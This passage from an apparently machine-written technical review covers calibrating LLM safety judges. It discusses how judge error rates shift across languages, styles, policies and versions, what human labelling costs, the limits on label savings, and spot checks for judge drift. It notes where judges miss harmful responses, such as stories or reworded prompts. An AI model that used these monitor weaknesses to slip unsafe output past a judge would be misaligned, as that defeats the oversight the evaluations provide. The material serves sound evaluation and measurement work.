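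When a judge becomes more lenient or stricter, either its sensitivity or its specificity rises and the other falls. J may hardly change, but according to the error formula, the two effects add up in the corrected score. When Eiras and colleagues turned responses into stories, WildGuard's sensitivity fell by ten points and its specificity rose by six, so J fell by only 0.04. Testers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, in addition to ΔJ. In Fiedler's data, at least one of the two rates differed clearly between the models in four of the six failures, including the two that ΔJ detected. In the remaining two failures, the interval for the difference in one rate only just included zero.

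These problems are worse when judge quality is low. In a simulation where one model's J was 0.3 and the other's was 0.6, the shared correction biased the comparison more than making no correction did.

### A calibration that carried over

There is some encouraging evidence that a judge's agreement with human labels can stay high across languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses to harmful requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa for whether a response was unsafe was 0.92 for 75 English responses, 0.82 for 55 Chinese ones and 0.81 for 55 responses to the mixed-language requests. Agreement on refusals ranged from 0.85 to 0.95.

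The paper describes this agreement as stable, which is a fair rough summary, but the samples are small. If a quarter of the responses in each group were unsafe, the kappas would correspond to about two disagreements in English and four in each of the other groups, and the interval around 0.81 would run from roughly 0.6 to nearly 1. The results make a collapse in agreement in Chinese very unlikely, but they can't rule out a drop in specificity of a few points, which would be enough to distort a corrected score when harm is rare. Only one person annotated the responses, so the level of agreement between human annotators is unknown.

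Alloula and colleagues found some indirect evidence that language is not the main obstacle. About half of their multilingual prompts needed local knowledge, but explaining the local terms to the judges did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges could already interpret them. Explanations did help with English slang and events from after July 2024, raising the F1 score, an overall measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on average. A judge can therefore do worse on new material simply because it can't interpret the words, and a short glossary in the prompt may partly fix that.

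### What separates the cases

| Source | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Language | Kappa between 0.81 and 0.92 |
| Eiras and colleagues | Style, here from plain replies to stories | Sensitivity between 24 points lower and 2 points higher |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Attack, tested model and subject | Accuracy often near chance on flagged responses |
| Singh and colleagues | Type of customer service call | Safety scores moderately low in retail, far too low in telecom |
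| Fiedler | Tested model | Ranking reversed in biology |
| Alloula and colleagues | Policy | 5% of verdicts changed when over 15% should have |
| Zhang | Wording of the judge's prompt | Harmful rate moved by up to 24 points |

The successful case had a narrow rubric. The judge had to decide whether a response contained useful, concrete help with a harmful request. The prompt included an instruction to judge content rather than tone and a note that the response could be in any language. The underlying requests and the policy were the same in every group. The policy was also conventional, so a judge that relied on its training instead of the rubric would probably have done almost as well.

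Where a calibration failed to carry over, the new domain usually contained more cases that the rubric didn't settle or that the judge's training led it to decide differently. For example, handing a caller to a person is more ambiguous than giving instructions for a weapon. Copyright, where Zhang found the largest swings, is also ambiguous, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase is a violation. The main exception is the HarmBench classifier's trouble with stories. The human labels hardly changed, so the judge was less accurate on the same content when it was presented as a story.

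Testers can use this to guess where a calibration is most at risk. The judge's old error rates are very unlikely to hold if human raters disagree with each other more on the new responses than they did on the old ones. If people find the new responses about as easy to label under the same rubric, the error rates have a reasonable chance of being similar, but the stories show that this isn't guaranteed, so a spot check with new human labels is still necessary.

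### Whether stronger judges narrow the gap

The worst accuracy figures come from older, specialised judges. Schwinn and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues mostly tested classifiers from 2023 and 2024, so their results don't show that a current general-purpose model would do as badly on stories or distorted text. Better reading comprehension should help with changes of style and language, and the good results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Chinese fit that expectation.

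But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in Zhang's study, where rewording the prompt moved one model's harmful rate by 24 points. Its calibration therefore appears to carry over well between languages but badly between prompts. The kind of change seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the judge.

Other comparisons also suggest that larger or newer models are not always better judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found no consistent advantage for the larger model in each family, and GPT-4o was slightly more susceptible to apologies than GPT-4o mini. In the telecom calls, GPT-5 was no closer to the human safety scores than GPT-4.1. The weaknesses reported in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* persisted with a frontier-scale judge.

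Resistance to a new policy may be especially slow to disappear, because it doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. The judges that ignored Alloula and colleagues' revised policies could mostly apply the rule about ball sports. Developers train models hard to treat certain material as unsafe, and a judge that stopped doing so whenever a prompt told it to would be easier to manipulate. Training for judging specifically may help more than general progress. *Reliable to Expressive*, by Lim, Choi and Kim, proposes training safety judges on many different rubrics so that they learn to apply the criteria they are given instead of memorising one template.

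None of these studies tested the newest models, such as the Claude Opus 5.5 that judged *DailySafe*, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. A team with a strong current judge can reasonably expect its calibration to hold in another language under the same conventional rubric, but has no comparable reason to expect it to hold under a different policy.

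## What a calibration costs, and when it has to be repeated

A team that can't rely on an old calibration has to pay for a new one. The cost has three parts:

cost = preparation + (items × raters × time per item × hourly pay) + (corpus size × price per judge call)

Suppose three raters each label 300 items, take four minutes per item and are paid $60 an hour. The labelling would take 60 hours in total and cost $3,600. Labelling all 10,000 responses in the running example would take the same raters 2,000 hours and cost $120,000.

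A plausible allowance for writing the rubric, training the raters and analysing the results is $1,200. The judge costs very little to run. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), gives a cost of $0.19 for GPT-4.1 to grade 47 essays, or about 0.4 cents each. At that price, scoring the whole corpus costs $40, which brings the total to $4,840. The table gives the cost per response.

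| Corpus size | One calibration | Twelve domains, each with its own sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.80 | Not possible |
| 10,000 | $0.48 | $4.44 |
| 100,000 | $0.05 | $0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $0.05 |

The cost per response falls as the corpus grows because only the number of judge calls grows with it, but the calibration error stays the same. Using a separate sample for each of the twelve domains raises the cost about ninefold for a corpus of 10,000 responses. Those samples total 3,600 responses, which is more than a third of that corpus and more than the entire smallest corpus. The last column also assumes that all twelve domains share a rubric, and writing eleven more rubrics could add $13,200.

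### Published times and rates

Four minutes per item is optimistic for long texts. Dev and colleagues' graders took about five hours to grade 47 essays (6.4 minutes each) and about four hours to grade 48 biology answers (5 minutes each). At those speeds, having three raters grade 300 items would cost about $5,700 for essays and $4,500 for biology answers.

The $60 an hour in that study paid for administrative and research assistants, not experts. If a specialist costs $150 an hour and needs eight minutes per response (both figures are assumptions), labelling the same 300 items costs $18,000. Dev and colleagues put the recommended rate on the crowd-work platform Prolific at $15.98 an hour with fees, which would reduce the cost to about $960. The choice of raters changes the cost by a factor of nearly 20, but hiring lay raters is a poor way to save money if they can't recognise the harm. It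 is safer to save money by using two raters and adding a third only when they disagree. If they disagree on one item in ten, the labelling costs $2,520 at $60 an hour, instead of $3,600.

### What the RAND comparison measured

Dev and colleagues also tested how accurate cheap judges are. One of their four test sets was 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had marked each response, giving it a score from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric in its prompt was off by an average of 9.8% of the scale, compared with 34.6% for Prometheus, an older model built for grading. When a model rewrote the rubric first, GPT-4.1's error rose to 43.6%.

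These are average errors, so they can't replace sensitivity and specificity. An average error of 10% could mean that one verdict in ten was completely wrong, and all of those wrong verdicts could be misses.

The comparison with people covered only the essays and the biology answers, with three non-experts on each. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' 16%. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower after adjusting for differences between graders, a difference that could easily be chance. The graders could use AI tools. Dev and colleagues call the pilot small and preliminary, and it doesn't show that a judge can replace lay raters on safety material.

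Each human grader cost $300 for the essays and $240 for the biology answers, about 1,500 times as much as the judge. At Prolific's rates, a grader would cost about 400 times as much. Dev and colleagues point out that these ratios assume expert scores already exist to check the judge against. When the team has to pay for those scores too, labelling everything by hand in the running example costs about 25 times as much as using the judge.

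Even that figure flatters the judge, because nobody needs 10,000 human labels to estimate one percentage.

### How many human labels a judge saves

A fairer comparison is with the number of random human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. In the running example, 300 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 600 labels alone. The judge therefore saves about 300 labels, or $3,600, for $40 of computing. This is a good bargain, but people still have to do half the labelling.

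Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving has a ceiling. They first show that when people label a random sample, no unbiased method can beat tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI). However many responses the judge scores, it can multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ² is again the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels. They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's own true score. The judge is then worth at most a doubling of the human labels.

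In a safety evaluation, the tested model's score is the share of its responses that are safe. The condition therefore holds when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsafe responses. The mistakes are misses plus false alarms, and the unsafe responses are misses plus correct flags. Misses count toward both totals, so they cancel, and the ceiling of two applies whenever there are at least as many false alarms as correct flags, meaning that no more than half of the judge's flags are right.

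The table applies this to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Unsafe responses | Judge's mistakes | Flags that are right | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% | 27% | 1.3 labels |
| 5% | 5.3% | 49% | 1.7 labels |
| 8.2% | 5.4% | 62% | 2.1 labels |
| 20% | 6.0% | 82% | 3.1 labels |

A given judge saves fewer human labels as the tested model gets safer. If 1% of responses are unsafe, the judge's labels must match human labels more than 99% of the time before the savings can exceed the ceiling.

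Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. The multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither test concerns safety. But the proof depends only on error rates, so a newer judge can exceed the ceiling only by making fewer mistakes.

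Teams can reduce the number of human labels they need in two ways. They can have the judge report a probability instead of a bare verdict. This further reduced the labels needed in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, though the total reduction did not exceed a factor of two for the strongest models tested. Teams can also label a set number of flagged and passed responses instead of sampling at random from all responses. In the running example, labels on 100 of each give about the same precision as 700 labels on randomly chosen responses.

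*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also considers how to divide a budget between a cheap judge and expensive raters. It reports the same precision for a far smaller budget, especially where some items are much harder than others. However, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that choosing items by the judge's uncertainty is, in large samples, no better than a fixed sampling rate for estimating an average with PPI.

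For planning, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* restates the ceiling as a minimum number of human labels. To match the precision of n human labels, a team needs at least n × (1 − ρ²) of them. With ρ² at 0.7, matching the precision of 200 labels takes at least 60. A team could reach it with 65 labels and 2,000 judge verdicts, or with 100 labels and 400 verdicts.

The paper's framework also helps a team that works across several domains but needs only one overall score. In one example, the judge has a ρ² of 0.8 on one half of the material and 0.3 on the other. Putting 33 labels on the first half and 61 on the second, 94 in total, matches 200 random labels. Putting 150 labels on the first half, where the judge is already good, would raise the total needed to 195.

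### Events that end a calibration's validity

The cost of repeating a calibration depends mainly on whether the old human labels can be reused. They can if only the judge has changed, and the new judge can score the same 300 responses for about a dollar. New kinds of response need new human labels. The costs below use the same assumptions as before.

| Event | Old human labels | First step | Cost |
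|---|---|---|---|
| New judge version, or edited judge prompt | Still valid | Re-score the old sample | About $1 |
| Rubric edit that changes what counts as unsafe | No longer valid where the edit applies | Relabel the affected items | Up to $3,600 |
| New tested model, language or domain | Valid only for the old responses | Label a small sample of new responses | About $500 |
| Marked change in the flagged share | Valid for the old responses | Re-score the old sample, then label some new responses | $1 to $500 |

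The table should include testing a new model as a reason to recalibrate, even when the prompts stay the same. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, and Fiedler shows that this can reverse a ranking.

A change in the flagged share is the hardest event to interpret. With 10,000 responses in each of two evaluations, a rise from 12% to 13.5% is very unlikely to be chance, but it could come from either the tested model or the judge. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled items and have the current judge re-score them regularly. Because the responses and labels stay the same, any change in the result must come from the judge.

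If the judge's verdicts on the fixed set hold steady, the new responses have changed, though not necessarily in how safe they are. For example, the tested model may have started writing longer refusals that the judge wrongly flags, and the fixed set contains none of those. People have to read some of the new responses to find out whether their safety has changed.

A stable flagged share doesn't guarantee that the calibration still holds, either. If the judge's specificity rose from 95% to 98% while the share of unsafe responses rose from 8.2% to 11.4%, the judge would still flag 12% of responses.

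### How much judges change between versions

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes. Studies from 2026 have measured such shifts, mostly outside safety.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study moved the average score by more than chance would explain. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 raised it by 45 points, and replacing 4.5 with 4.6 lowered it by 133. In four of the five cases, agreement with human scores also clearly changed. Staying on an old version works only until the provider withdraws it, as happened with Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

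*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used machine learning research proposals to test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. A new version of Qwen was more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one. On code reviews, the same Mistral version's scores still separated good work from bad, so a team can't rely on a check that someone else ran on other material.

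The size of a shift can also depend on the items. The two GPT versions' scores fell on different sides of the acceptance threshold 12.5% of the time on 48 items that Zhang and Yang had selected for checking, and 33% of the time on the larger pool.

Naming a dated version may not guarantee that the model stays the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect that appeared clearly with a dated GPT-4o version in May was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, after checking that the protocol and model name had not changed. That is plausible, but a fault elsewhere in the software could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

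The one direct result on safety is more reassuring. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a safety judge called Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, and a later version confidently passed 29. The new version hadn't fixed the weakness, but a team that had already measured and corrected for it would have lost little by not recalibrating.

### Re-scoring the old sample

Re-scoring is inexpensive, and it detects changes in the judge well because both versions score the same responses. Suppose the old version matched 276 of 300 human labels (92%) and the new one matches 264 (88%). If the versions disagree on 18 responses and the old one was right about 15 of them, a drop like this would happen by chance about once in 260 times. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes, while the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.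 Safety teams need more items than this because a two-way verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set and a fresh set of shifted material, and counting how often the outcome changes. For a judge, the permanent set is the old calibration sample. A team should count changes in each direction separately, because ten new misses and ten fewer false alarms leave percentage agreement unchanged. Running the old version twice also helps, since some verdicts change between runs of the same judge.

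Teams that constantly check for changes need to correct for repeated testing. Li simulated the common practice of testing after every new observation and raising an alarm whenever the result passes the usual 5% threshold. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a sequential test that stays valid however often the team checks. A simpler option is to check only at fixed times, such as before each published evaluation.

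### A spot check for new responses

When the responses are new, people have to label some of them, but a small sample may be enough to reveal a serious problem. The number of items depends on how large a fall in agreement the team wants to detect:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

p₀ is the old agreement and p₁ is the lower agreement that the check should detect. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the check 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall to p₁.

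For a fall from 92% to 80%, the formula gives (0.446 + 0.337)² / 0.0144, or 43 items. For a fall from 92% to 88%, it gives about 325, nearly eight times as many, because the fall is a third of the size and the formula divides by its square.

The team labels 43 random responses and recalibrates if the judge gets seven or more wrong. This rule triggers a recalibration about 5% of the time if agreement is still 92%, only 25% of the time if it has fallen to 88%, and 78% of the time if it has fallen to 80%.

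With three raters, a spot check of 43 items costs $516. Checking 325 items would cost $3,900, more than the labelling for a full calibration of 300, so a spot check is worth buying only to catch large failures. Passing one also proves little, because if the judge gets 3 of the 43 items wrong, its true agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 99%.

The formula treats the old 92% as exact. If it was estimated from 300 labels, the check needs about 55 items to detect a fall to 80%. Detecting a fall to 88% would take thousands of items, because the old figure is uncertain by about three points either way.

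Percentage agreement is also a poor way to detect missed unsafe responses. When 8.2% of responses are unsafe, a drop in the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 60% lowers agreement only from 94.6% to 92.1%. It makes more sense to apply the formula to sensitivity and specificity separately. Detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 85% takes about 44 safe responses, which a small random sample can nearly supply. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% takes about 20 unsafe responses. Finding those at random would mean reading about 240 responses, so the team should screen for them instead.

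A team with twelve new domains could check them all for about $6,200, compared with $43,200 for twelve full samples. Even if the old calibration held in every domain, the team would have a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm. It could reasonably label another 43 responses in any domain that fails before paying for a full calibration there.

### When old and new samples can be pooled

A team with new human labels can sometimes combine them with its old ones. If only the judge has changed, the team can re-score the old responses with the new judge and pool the two sets, because every verdict then comes from the same judge. It can also pool them when the judge, prompt and rubric are unchanged and the new responses come from the same source as the old, such as a second batch of answers from the same model to the same kind of prompt.

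Passing a spot check isn't enough to justify pooling across domains. If the old sample has 275 safe responses with a specificity of 95%, and the new one has 40 with a specificity of 85%, the pooled specificity is 93.7%. In the customer service example, where 8.2% of responses were actually unsafe, correcting with the pooled figure gives an estimated unsafe rate of 17.8%. The old calibration alone gave 19.1%, so adding the new labels barely reduces the error and mostly makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

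Where pooling is justified, the team should pool the sensitivity counts and the specificity counts separately and use them in the Rogan-Gladen correction, not in PPI. The team should decide whether to pool before it sees the new results. Otherwise it will tend to pool when the new labels agree with the old ones and start again when they don't, which makes the judge look more stable than it is.

If there is any doubt about combining old and new labels, only the new ones should be used to correct the new score. The old ones are still useful for testing the next version of the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) argues for collecting some human labels continually, because even a very accurate judge can't perfectly reproduce individual human judgements. A team that labels 50 random responses in every evaluation spends $600 each time, and after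 six rounds with the same judge and the same kind of material it has 300 more labels.
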